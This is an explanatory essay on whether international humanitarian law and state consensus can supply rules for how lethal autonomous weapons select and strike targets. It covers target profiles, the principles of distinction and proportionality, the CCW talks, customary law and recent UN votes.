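# Can international legal consensus supply rules for how autonomous weapons behave?

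## What is being asked of international law?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Diplomats usually call these weapons "LAWS", for lethal autonomous weapons systems. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, from landmines to the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship, and newer types can search a wide area for hours.

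Autonomous weapons can strike without a person approving each strike, so people must decide beforehand what the weapons may hit and when they must hold fire. Many governments maintain that international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, already supplies these rules because it governs how the parties to a conflict may fight. Governments have debated the matter since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. It remains open whether IHL, and the agreement behind it, is definite enough to guide the people who design and use these weapons.

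### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, uses nearly the same words. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard" view and find it too broad for most purposes. It covers landmines, missile interceptors and, on a literal reading, even a chatbot that picks out foreign users and sends them propaganda. They also object to narrower definitions, because a government or scholar can choose one that settles the debate in advance. British doctrine of 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", so the Ministry of Defence could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Similarly, defining autonomy as learning during use would all but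 outlaw the weapons by definition, because armed forces almost certainly could not test such a machine as the law requires.

Under the broad definition, an autonomous weapon may be crude or complex and need not involve artificial intelligence, according to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025). Navigating by itself, or following a target that a person has already picked, does not make a weapon autonomous. The Pentagon's directive similarly classes a guided missile that homes in on a target chosen by its operator as "semi-autonomous" rather than autonomous, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. The directive also excludes mines, although they fit its wording.

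### From sensor reading to strike

Whereas a gunner who fires a shell chooses where and when it strikes, the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a kind of target, and the place and moment depend on what the sensors detect. Richard Moyes describes the steps in *Target profiles* (2019), a paper for the British weapons-policy organisation Article 36. Sensors produce data about the surroundings. A mechanism or a computer compares the data with a target profile, the generalised pattern of sensor readings that represents a target. If the data match and any other conditions are met, the weapon applies force. In a simple anti-personnel mine, the pressure plate is the sensor, a spring makes the comparison, and the profile is any weight above about 10 kg. An anti-vehicle mine works the same way, with a threshold of around 150 kg and a bigger charge. Other weapons use the heat shape of an armoured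 vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile.

A profile only approximates what its designer had in mind. A soldier meets a ten-kilogram weight threshold, but so does a child or a goat. If designers narrow the profile, the weapon fails to recognize some real targets whose sensor readings fall slightly outside it. If they widen it, the weapon hits more unintended targets, and the user has to be stricter about where to switch it on. Machine learning makes the gap between the profile and the intended target harder to measure, because engineers may not know which features produce a match, and false matches may look nothing like the target to a person.

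The gap causes the least trouble in defensive weapons. The Phalanx is an American gun that protects ships at close range. Its computer calculates whether an object on the radar is approaching, whether it is on course to hit the ship and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects within a preset speed range, which the crew can adjust, and few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries.

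Active protection systems do the same job for tanks and other armoured vehicles. Armies leave people out of the process because no operator could approve each shot quickly enough. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a 300-millisecond reaction time can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within ten metres.

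Loitering munitions are harder to classify. These are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area, find a target and dive into it. Operators steer most of them by remote control, but in 2017 SIPRI identified four models in service, all Israeli, that could find and attack a target alone after launch. One of them, the Harpy, flies to a set area and searches for enemy radar emissions; a later version can stay up for nine hours. The British Brimstone missile also searches an assigned area, but it looks for armoured vehicles and does not circle. It reportedly rejects the radar images of buses, cars and buildings. The operator still has to judge before launch whether civilians or friendly troops are in the area.

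According to the ICRC, armed forces now use autonomous weapons fairly cautiously, typically against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can step in. Mines are the main exception, and their record led states to restrict them and then to write a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also sees this caution weakening as developers widen the range of targets and settings and bring AI into targeting.

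A hypothetical case shows what could happen if they loosen further. A commander activates a loitering weapon for two hours over a square ten kilometres on each side, to destroy enemy vehicles. The weapon cannot detect which side a vehicle belongs to, only whether it matches a target profile. Suppose that profile is the heat of a vehicle engine, an example that Moyes also uses. Every vehicle in the square with its engine running then matches. If the square contains ten army lorries and forty civilian cars, all equally likely to come into view, a single strike has a one in five chance of hitting a lorry. A profile based on the outline of one model of tank would make a strike more likely to hit a military vehicle, but the weapon would miss the lorries altogether. Circumstances can also change during the two hours. A tank crew may surrender, a bus full of refugees may stop beside a tank, or the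 army may commandeer a farmer's truck and give it back.

### The law that applies

IHL comes from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because they generally follow them and accept them as legally required. Most of the modern treaty rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which several military powers have not joined. The Protocol does not mention autonomous weapons by name, but IHL applies to all means and methods of warfare, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI confirms. In 2019 the parties to the CCW reaffirmed that IHL covers autonomous weapons. Three of its principles are especially relevant to them.

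Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. In the loitering-weapon case, a working enemy tank is a lawful target and a family car is not. The farmer's truck is a lawful target only while the army is using it.

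Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A tank remains a military objective when a civilian bus pulls up next to it, but the commander must judge whether the likely deaths on the bus would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the tank.

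Those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions. They must do what is feasible to check that the target is lawful and to choose means that spare civilians, and they must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. The commander with the loitering weapon must do much of this before the two hours begin.

### Rules and standards

A legal requirement is determinate if competent people who agree on the facts reach the same answer when they apply it. Two officers may disagree about the facts, such as whether a lorry is carrying soldiers, because the picture is blurred. Engineers could resolve that with a better camera. But if the officers agree that the lorry carries six soldiers and six civilian mechanics, and still disagree about whether they may destroy it, their disagreement is about the law and a better camera won't resolve it.

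Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. "No mines without self-destruction" is a rule, and an inspector can check compliance by opening the mine and looking for the mechanism. "Not excessive" is a standard, which gives a value and leaves the weighing to whoever applies it. Rules are predictable, but they can fit badly. Unless the drafters add a time limit, a mine that destroys itself after ten years satisfies this rule as well as one that does so after a day. Standards can be adapted to circumstances, but two honest people may apply the same standard and reach different conclusions. Extreme cases are clear, since anyone would agree that flattening a full hospital to kill one sentry is excessive. Standards are hard to apply in the cases between that and the harmless ones.

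States sometimes want a standard because it is flexible. The US directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not precise enough for an engineer to use as a specification. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" and explains that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of war and even functions of a single weapon.

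The distinction matters for autonomous weapons because a target profile is itself a rule, usually as simple as striking if the sensor readings match. Where the law supplies only a standard, people can either convert it into something a machine can compute, or apply it themselves before activation and use the weapon only where every strike it might make would be lawful. The ICRC takes the second approach. It holds that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula", and that judging whether an attack is lawful is a task for humans. It is also pressing states for a new treaty, and acknowledges that lawyers disagree even about what counts as one "attack" when a weapon can strike several times.

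### Three meanings of consensus

When governments speak of a legal consensus, they may mean that states agree on the wording of a text, that they agree on what it requires in a given case, or that they accept it as binding. States can reach one kind of agreement without the others. They can all sign a treaty but read its main clause in opposite ways, or share a clear understanding of a guideline that none of them has to follow. The claim that existing law already settles how autonomous weapons should behave therefore needs a separate test for each kind of agreement.

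Agreement on wording is the easiest kind to reach. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument, including a description of lethal autonomous weapons. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the description leaves key questions unresolved, including whether it covers a sensor that is merely able to feed data to such a weapon.

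There is less agreement on particular cases. Under a common reading, the ban on indiscriminate attacks prohibits the use of any autonomous weapon that cannot be aimed at a "specific military objective". SIPRI (2023) reported disagreement over whether a whole class of targets can satisfy that phrase. The loitering-weapon case depends largely on the answer, because "enemy vehicles in this square" is a class. If a class is specific enough, the commander has identified an objective by the time of activation; if not, the commander has launched the weapon without one, however good its sensors are.

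The expert group's mandate postponed the question of whether states would agree to be bound. Opening the group's final session, the chair reminded delegates that their task was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, so the result could be a treaty or something weaker. On 21 November 2026 states agreed to open a path towards an international agreement. A majority favoured a legally binding one, while countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express (2026). Two armies could therefore accept the same wording on what a loitering weapon may do in its two hours, and understand it in the same way, while only one was legally bound by it.

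## Does the law address weapons or only the people who use them?

International humanitarian law (IHL) binds states and, through them, their commanders and soldiers, but not their weapons. Critics can therefore object that taking rules from IHL and programming them into an autonomous weapon is a category mistake. A rifle can neither obey nor break the law, and on this view, adding sensors and a computer does not change that.

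### Who owes the duties

The best evidence for the objection is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack (reproduced in Queguiner's survey of these precautions). Its first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians, without naming who must take it. The second requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify their targets. At a 2021 meeting of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), one speaker argued that the duty falls on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to take a precaution. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only officers above a given level of command. The speaker and these states disagree about which people owe the duty, but they all assume that people owe it.

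The ICRC reasons that IHL can operate only through human decisions and actions, because states and armed groups are abstract entities. A machine may do technical tasks such as measuring the heat of an engine, but a person must judge whether the target is a military objective and whether the machine's processing is good enough for the attack to be lawful. The ICRC holds that nobody can delegate these judgements to a machine. It also points out that when supporters of autonomous weapons speak of a weapon's "decision", a human being still decided to launch it.

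The United States has resisted the new treaty that the ICRC wants, but it agrees with the ICRC about who owes the legal duties. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a paper for the CCW talks, points out that machines are neither states nor persons under the law. A weapon does not have to work out whether its target is a military objective or whether the civilian harm would be excessive; people only have to be able to use it consistently with the rules on both. Armies have fired homing missiles for decades, and the law has never required the missiles to check that an attack was legal.

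In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States quoted its Law of War Manual: "The law of war does not require weapons to make legal determinations". It also cited a 2019 consensus conclusion by the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that international humanitarian law "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not machines".

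The law does ban some weapons outright, including chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind, and it bans any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. But these are also rules for states about what they may not use. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) adds that distinction regulates the use of weapons rather than the weapons themselves, so it can limit where and when commanders use autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on them.

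Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, defends a rival view in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that a future weapon might perform it as well as a person, or better. He also quotes the scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on humans as a product of its history that could change with the times.

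The words "those who plan or decide" in Article 57 count against Jensen, because the drafters of 1977 were very unlikely to have had machines in mind. But while the wording makes those people responsible for the precautions, it leaves open how much of the work they may delegate to a tool. A commander who relies on radar to verify a target does not violate Article 57 by doing so. The main disagreement is over whether a tool may supply the legal conclusion as well as the facts.

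The United States and six allies proposed draft articles, described in the 2024 submission, under which a combatant may rely on an autonomous function in good faith and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is.

### Deriving a norm for the machine

Even if the law imposes no duties on an autonomous weapon, engineers have to program its behaviour, and they can derive that behaviour from the user's duties. The Law of War Manual is compatible with this approach, because it accepts that a weapon may make "factual determinations", such as whether to select and engage a target. Whether sensor data match a target profile is a question of fact. The user has to make the legal judgement that the weapon may lawfully strike anything matching the profile in that place and during that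 period.

Before activating a weapon, the user must judge that every strike it could make, given its target profile, area and time limit, would be lawful. The norm for the weapon is then to behave in whatever way keeps that judgement true.

Suppose the commander in the loitering-weapon case uses a profile based on the outline of an enemy tank, and concludes that for the next two hours only tanks will match it and no civilians will be near them. The weapon must then strike only objects that match the profile, stay inside the square and shut down after two hours. If its sensors can detect people on foot, it should also hold fire when they appear beside a tank. The Protocol contains none of these instructions, and the weapon can follow them without any concept of a civilian or of excessive harm. A commander who reached different conclusions about another square would need to give different instructions.

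A problem arises when *L* changes after activation. If a tank crew surrenders, a strike on the tank may drop out of *L* but remain in *S*. Engineers could try to make the weapon detect surrender, which would remove that strike from *S* as well. Or the user could choose only targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between activation and strike, as the ICRC recommends. Either way, the user has to anticipate the change.

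Derived norms will often be stricter than the law. For example, a commander who uses the tank profile breaks no law if the weapon does not attack the army lorries, though losing those targets may be a military disadvantage.

American policy already relies on this kind of derivation. The 2017 paper observes that targeting questions normally arise only in a particular operation, but that designers of autonomous weapons can consider them during development to an extent that seems unique. It suggests that engineers might build in mechanisms that reduce civilian casualties without reducing military advantage. As a simple example of how autonomy can protect civilians, it gives munitions that deactivate or destroy themselves. The draft articles go further and list prohibitions that are addressed to designers but describe what the machine may do. For example, an autonomous weapon must not be designed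 to target civilians or spread terror among them.

*US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) also recognises that a commander may use a weapon to strike specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating it. The commander must then judge a description of targets rather than individual ones.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2023) proposes recording such judgements in an "advance control directive". She starts from the advance care directive, in which people set out what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. An advance control directive would set out, before deployment, what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast or too slowly for people to follow. The people who write it would first work with the system in simulations and exercises. A simulation could slow down a split-second defence so that they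 could examine each decision, or compress a long undersea patrol enough to hold their attention.

The comparison with medicine is limited because a doctor can notice that a patient's directive did not foresee the present emergency and ask what the patient would have wanted. A weapon that only matches sensor readings cannot do this, so its directive has to include a default for unforeseen cases. Holding fire would usually be the safest default, but if a ship's missile defence holds fire, the ship may be lost.

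The method also depends on somebody exercising judgement. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets during the Gaza war, often spent only about twenty seconds on each recommendation before authorising a strike. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes, but the case shows how a person can hold the legal duty while leaving most of the judgement to a machine. In its 2024 submission, the United States acknowledges that an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises little judgement, however much control the operator has over the weapon.

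### Asking the machine to apply the law

A more ambitious design would have the machine apply the legal test itself. Before each strike, it would determine whether that strike belongs to *L*, which would require it to interpret terms such as "civilian" and "excessive". The anthropologist Lucy Suchman doubts that this can work. Her briefing paper for the CCW talks, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, contrasts the rules in an algorithm with military rules, which always require interpretation.

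That contrast was sharper when programmers had to translate every rule into code. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that much legal scholarship still assumes rules must be hard-coded, although leading AI systems can now read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. They propose designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, so the proposal does not directly concern munitions.

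O'Keefe and colleagues accept the premise of the category objection, writing that modern law always directs its commands at human beings, even when it regulates corporations or protects animals. They propose changing the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, much as earlier lawmakers invented legal personality for corporations. Applying this proposal to autonomous weapons would require new law, but governments that rely on existing IHL say no such change is necessary.

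The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues does address a weakness in derived norms, which help only a user who wants to comply. If a commander deliberately loads a target profile for civilian buses, a weapon that follows its instructions will attack them, while a law-following machine would refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about this kind of abuse in government, where AI agents might carry out unlawful orders more readily than human officials. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study of the proposal, traces it to the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee remains bound by the law when acting for an employer, which stops the employer from profiting by passing the harm on to outsiders.

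A machine's actions can be checked against the law without giving the machine the legal duty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI agent to an identified legal person and checking the agent's actions against machine-readable legal instruments as it operates. The paper's definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons.

An army could use such a check only as a veto. Before activating the weapon, the user would still have to judge that every possible strike was lawful, and the machine could cancel strikes but never add any. A mistaken veto would mean missing a lawful target or, in a defensive weapon, perhaps the deaths of people it was protecting. The veto would make unlawful strikes more likely only if users relied on it and took less care themselves. This also fits the American view that a weapon's ability to assess legal questions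 can help people carry out their duties without replacing their judgement.

### Why law rather than ethics?

Engineers could instead try to derive a weapon's behaviour from ethics, but people disagree about ethics, and enemies at war may disagree more than most. The philosopher Iason Gabriel addressed this problem for AI in general in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can all endorse, rather than try to identify the one true moral theory and build it into machines.

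Law is an obvious place to look for rules on how autonomous weapons should behave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including Gabriel, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules and methods. It notes that people who cannot agree on whether an act is right may still have a procedure for finding out whether it is lawful. Lawmakers, at least ideally, work in public, and courts give reasons and refine the rules in real disputes. By contrast, private companies write most of the principles that now guide AI systems, with little public involvement. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly regard aligning AI with law as more legitimate than aligning it with values.

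The treaties of international humanitarian law are public, rival states have accepted many of the same rules, and armies employ lawyers to interpret them. If a country wrote its own moral code into its weapons, its enemies would have no particular reason to trust the code or copy it.

However, the argument from legitimacy is weaker for IHL than for domestic law. Kolt and colleagues rest it largely on democratic lawmaking, but both democratic and undemocratic governments negotiate the laws of war. Civilians under bombardment have usually had no vote on the rules, and courts rarely rule on individual strikes. States that consent to the rules have a reason to keep their promises to one another, but their consent does not show that the rules are morally right.

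International humanitarian law (IHL) gives soldiers on both sides the same permission to kill each other, whoever started the war. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues, most fully in *Killing in War* (2009), that this permission does not match morality because the two sides are not morally equal. In his view, a soldier who defends a country against unjust invasion has done nothing to lose the right not to be killed, and the invader does not gain a right to kill by joining an army. An autonomous weapon could follow IHL perfectly whether the invader or the defender used it.

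McMahan does not conclude that the law should simply copy morality. Each side usually believes its cause is just, and no authority can settle the question while the fighting continues. If the law allowed only the just side to kill, both sides would claim the permission, and soldiers the law already treated as murderers would have less reason to spare prisoners and civilians. One can therefore accept McMahan's criticism and still ask both sides to build the same legal limits into their weapons. But the criticism implies that a strike is not morally justified merely because it is lawful.

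The law may also require too little, because states that disagree tend to settle on limits that each can accept. A soldier may see good reasons to show more restraint than the law requires. For example, a sniper may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy soldier but may choose not to. In a statement to the CCW's 2015 meeting of experts, the United States reported the argument that autonomous weapons would lack the compassion that leads people to hold back when the law does not require it.

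Defenders of a legal approach can reply that the law sets only a minimum. Kolt and colleagues call it a "lower bound" that other approaches to ethics and safety should supplement. Armed forces can add their own restrictions, such as the one described in the 2015 statement. American policy then allowed lethal autonomous weapons under human supervision to defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks without higher-level approval, provided they did not select people as targets. The United States did not claim that IHL required this limit. The ICRC also says that states must address the ethical concerns about autonomous weapons as well as meet their legal obligations.

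The reply works less well for machines than for soldiers. IHL mostly forbids attacks and seldom requires them, so a soldier who is permitted to shoot can still decide not to. An autonomous weapon strikes whenever its programmed conditions are met. If designers program only the legal minimum, it will strike whenever the law permits. Any further restraint has to be written explicitly into the software or the user's orders, and whoever writes it must choose it on grounds other than the law.

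## Which rules bind every state?

Before designers can program even the legal minimum into a weapon, they need to know which law binds the army that will use it. Additional Protocol I binds the more than 170 states that have joined it, including Russia, China, Britain and France. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Türkiye did not sign. Israel, which builds the Harpy, and the United States, which builds the Phalanx, have long experience with autonomous weapons. These six states take their targeting rules mainly from customary law, which has no official text.

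### How practice becomes law

The International Law Commission (ILC), a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, published conclusions in 2018 on how to identify customary law. A customary rule needs both a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be universal or old.

The second element, *opinio juris*, is the belief that the law requires a practice, and it separates law from habit. Governments almost everywhere roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but leaving one out breaks no international law because no state believes that the law requires it. Armies likewise do many things out of caution or policy that they do not regard as legal duties.

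Lawyers look for evidence of both elements in what armies do in the field, and also in military manuals, diplomatic protests, court rulings and votes at the UN. Inaction can also count, but only if the state holds back deliberately. The fact that a country has no autonomous weapons is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it is following a rule against them.

Not every state's practice matters equally. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that the practice behind a new rule should include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". The ILC describes these as the states most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned by the rule, and warns that the phrase does not simply mean powerful states. Makers and users of autonomous weapons clearly qualify, and countries where others are likely to use the weapons also have a good claim. The legal scholar Kevin Jon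 Heller argued in 2018 that the United States has wrongly treated the doctrine as a privilege of militarily powerful states, and that the doctrine can equally give weight to states of the Global South.

A state can also escape a new rule by objecting to it, but it must do so clearly and publicly while the rule is still forming, and keep objecting afterwards. But no state can opt out of the few norms from which international law allows no exception. In 2022 the ILC counted the basic rules of IHL among these norms.

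### The ICRC study

The fullest attempt to write down the customary law of war is *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2005), a study by Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck for the ICRC. It lists 161 rules, and a second volume records the practice behind them. Fourteen of the rules bear most directly on what an autonomous weapon may strike.

| Rules | What they require | How firm they are |
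|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | Direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives | Undisputed |
| 11 to 13 | Make no indiscriminate attacks, such as attacks not directed at a specific military objective or bombardment that treats separate targets in a town as one | The ban is undisputed; its exact scope is not |
| 14 | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Undisputed as a principle |
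| 15 to 19 | Take constant care, verify targets, choose means that spare civilians, assess the likely harm, and cancel attacks that prove unlawful | The basic duty is undisputed; what counts as "feasible" is not |
| 20 | Warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it | Undisputed, with a wide exception |
| 21 | If several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Disputed by the United States |
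| 71 | Use no weapon that is by nature indiscriminate | The ban is undisputed; the list of weapons is not |

The best evidence for the core of this list comes from states outside the Protocol, since they have no treaty duty to follow its rules. In 1987 Michael Matheson, a senior lawyer at the US State Department, said his government supported several of the Protocol's principles, including the bans on attacking civilians and on disproportionate attacks, and the duty to take practicable precautions. Israel's Supreme Court applied distinction and proportionality as customary law in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called distinction a "cardinal" principle and held that the fundamental rules of IHL bind all states, whether or not they have ratified the treaties that contain them.

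Some of these rules are less settled. The US Army told the ICRC in 1991 that the Protocol's version of Rule 21 was not customary law, and that an attacker could decide that no such choice between targets was possible. With Rule 71, states disagree about which weapons count as indiscriminate. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck listed weapons that at least one state or manual had called indiscriminate, including landmines, Scud missiles and the German V-1 and V-2 rockets of the Second World War, but found too little agreement to conclude that custom bans them all. A government can therefore accept that indiscriminate weapons are unlawful while denying that its own autonomous weapon is one.

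### The American objection

The United States objected to the ICRC's methods. In a 2007 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, argued that the study relied too heavily on military manuals and other documents, and too little on what armies do in operations. They also objected that it gave weight to statements by the ICRC itself and by campaign groups, although only states make custom. They said it paid too little attention to practice that contradicted its rules, and treated countries with little experience of war much like those that had fought often.

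Bellinger and Haynes also objected that the study often inferred the second element, a sense of legal duty, from the practice itself, when it should have proved the two separately. A manual may tell soldiers to do something because it is good policy. And when a party to Additional Protocol I follows one of its rules, it may simply be keeping the treaty, which is little evidence of what the law requires of everyone else. The American jurist Richard Baxter had noticed decades earlier that the more states join a treaty, the harder it becomes to show what custom requires apart from it.

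Replying for the ICRC in the same journal, Henckaerts argued that manuals and official statements are themselves acts of state, and that outsiders can rarely observe battlefield conduct well enough to rely on it alone. He added that the study had listed organisations' views separately, had not used them to establish a rule without support from states, and had examined the practice of states outside the Protocol. On the question of specially affected states, he said that states that have fought wars have more practice to offer, but that every state has a legal interest in how others fight.

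The dispute does not undermine most of the targeting rules. Bellinger and Haynes accepted that many of the study's rules were binding, and the four they chose to examine in detail, none of which is in the table, concerned relief workers, the natural environment, exploding bullets and the power of national courts to try war crimes. Both methods give the same answer when the evidence is as broad as it is for distinction. They can differ when many states support a rule but few practise it, as with human control over autonomous weapons. In such cases, someone who relies on official statements may find custom where someone who relies on military operations finds none.

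### Has human control become a customary rule?

Some supporters of regulation think a new customary rule is emerging that requires people to keep a certain degree of control over any autonomous weapon. Such a rule would go beyond the duties in the table, which govern what commanders attack and how carefully they prepare, but not how closely anyone must supervise a weapon. Its supporters can point to agreed principles, UN votes and military practice.

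The parties to the CCW endorsed the eleven principles by consensus in 2019. One provides that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Under another, the interaction between humans and machines "may take various forms" and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all joined the consensus, so the support is representative. But the principles set no minimum degree of control. A commander could launch a loitering weapon, lose contact with it and arguably still retain responsibility by answering for whatever it hits. The states also affirmed the principles without prejudice to later discussions, which suggests that they did not intend to create a legal duty.

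The General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023. In its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 164 states supported the first resolution and five opposed it, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and eight states abstained, including China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye. The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

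Support has held up since. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The Assembly adopted a third on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN's catalogue entry for the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. A year earlier, the committee had voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions.

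These majorities do not make law by themselves. The ILC concluded that a resolution cannot create a customary rule, though it can be evidence of one if states also follow the rule and accept it as law. The International Court of Justice applied a similar test in 1996, when opponents of nuclear weapons cited a long series of Assembly resolutions condemning their use. The Court held that the resolutions showed deep concern but did not prove that states regarded the weapons as unlawful, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. The first, in 1961, passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions.

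The resolutions on autonomous weapons have won far more voting support than those on nuclear weapons, but their content is weaker. The nuclear resolutions declared the use of those weapons illegal, whereas these mostly arrange further discussion. The 2024 text set up talks in New York that were open to all UN members. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes earlier pressure from a few militarised states to narrow the text. The 2025 text called on the parties to the CCW to finish their set of elements ["with a view to future negotiations"]. A government could vote for these resolutions without believing that it already had a duty to keep a human in control.

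Some governments explained their votes in stronger terms. After voting in favour in 2023, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). This statement would help to prove custom if Egypt meant that existing law forbids such control, but "must" could also express a moral position or a demand for new law.

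The same doubt applies to the campaign for a treaty. By September 2026, 130 states had expressed support for a legally binding instrument, and 76 wanted to negotiate one on the basis of the expert group's text, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the coalition's research arm. Those 76 included 70 parties to the CCW, more than half of its membership. Opponents of the custom claim can argue that nobody asks for a law that already exists. Austria, which introduced the 2025 resolution, told the First Committee that establishing a legal framework with clear red lines remained a priority. But states sometimes write treaties to clarify duties they already have, and the ICRC wants a treaty partly for that reason. It believes existing law already implies strict limits, which a new instrument would spell out. Support for a treaty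 is therefore weak evidence for or against the custom claim.

Opposition from the states with the most military experience weakens the claim more. Automated Decision Research examined the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert group's session in March 2026. Thirteen supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had taken no position, a much narrower margin than in the Assembly. American and Russian opposition also weakened the outcome of the CCW's Review Conference in November, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It would be hard to call a rule on human control general if these states rejected it, no matter how many states without autonomous weapons supported it.

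The states most involved handle autonomous weapons in fairly consistent ways, but evidence that they do so from a sense of legal duty is lacking. According to the ICRC, armies supervise almost all their autonomous weapons, keep many of them fixed in place, and often use barriers or other measures to keep civilians out of range. A ship's crew has an obvious practical reason to supervise its missile defence, because the gun might otherwise shoot down a friendly aircraft. The American directive's demand for human judgement is Pentagon policy, which a later administration can change. Supervision is also not universal, since mines, the oldest and most common autonomous weapons, have no supervisor.

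### Türkiye's statement

Türkiye addressed customary law directly on 4 September 2026, while the CCW's expert group was finishing its set of elements. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate spoke shortly before the group adopted its report. She called the elements "a significant achievement" and said that Türkiye was ready to join the consensus, then explained what joining would and would not mean.

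Türkiye holds that the elements neither create nor change any obligation, and do not decide what kind of instrument might follow. It called the qualifications in the report's recommendations essential to its agreement. Several paragraphs state what governments "must" do, which Türkiye reads as referring to obligations each state already has. On that reading, a country outside Additional Protocol I takes on none of the Protocol's duties through the elements. Türkiye expressly applied this reading to legal reviews of new weapons, which the Protocol requires but the ICRC's 2005 study did not list among its customary rules.

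Türkiye's delegate said the country was willing to accept the paragraphs as "a technical reference", but that accepting them did not mean acknowledging them as "settled rules of customary international law". Such rules bind a country whatever treaties it has joined.

She also said that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL, and do not require a person to control a weapon directly and constantly in every phase of its use. In her reading, the text does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. Türkiye also regards the description of autonomous weapons in the elements as open to later revision.

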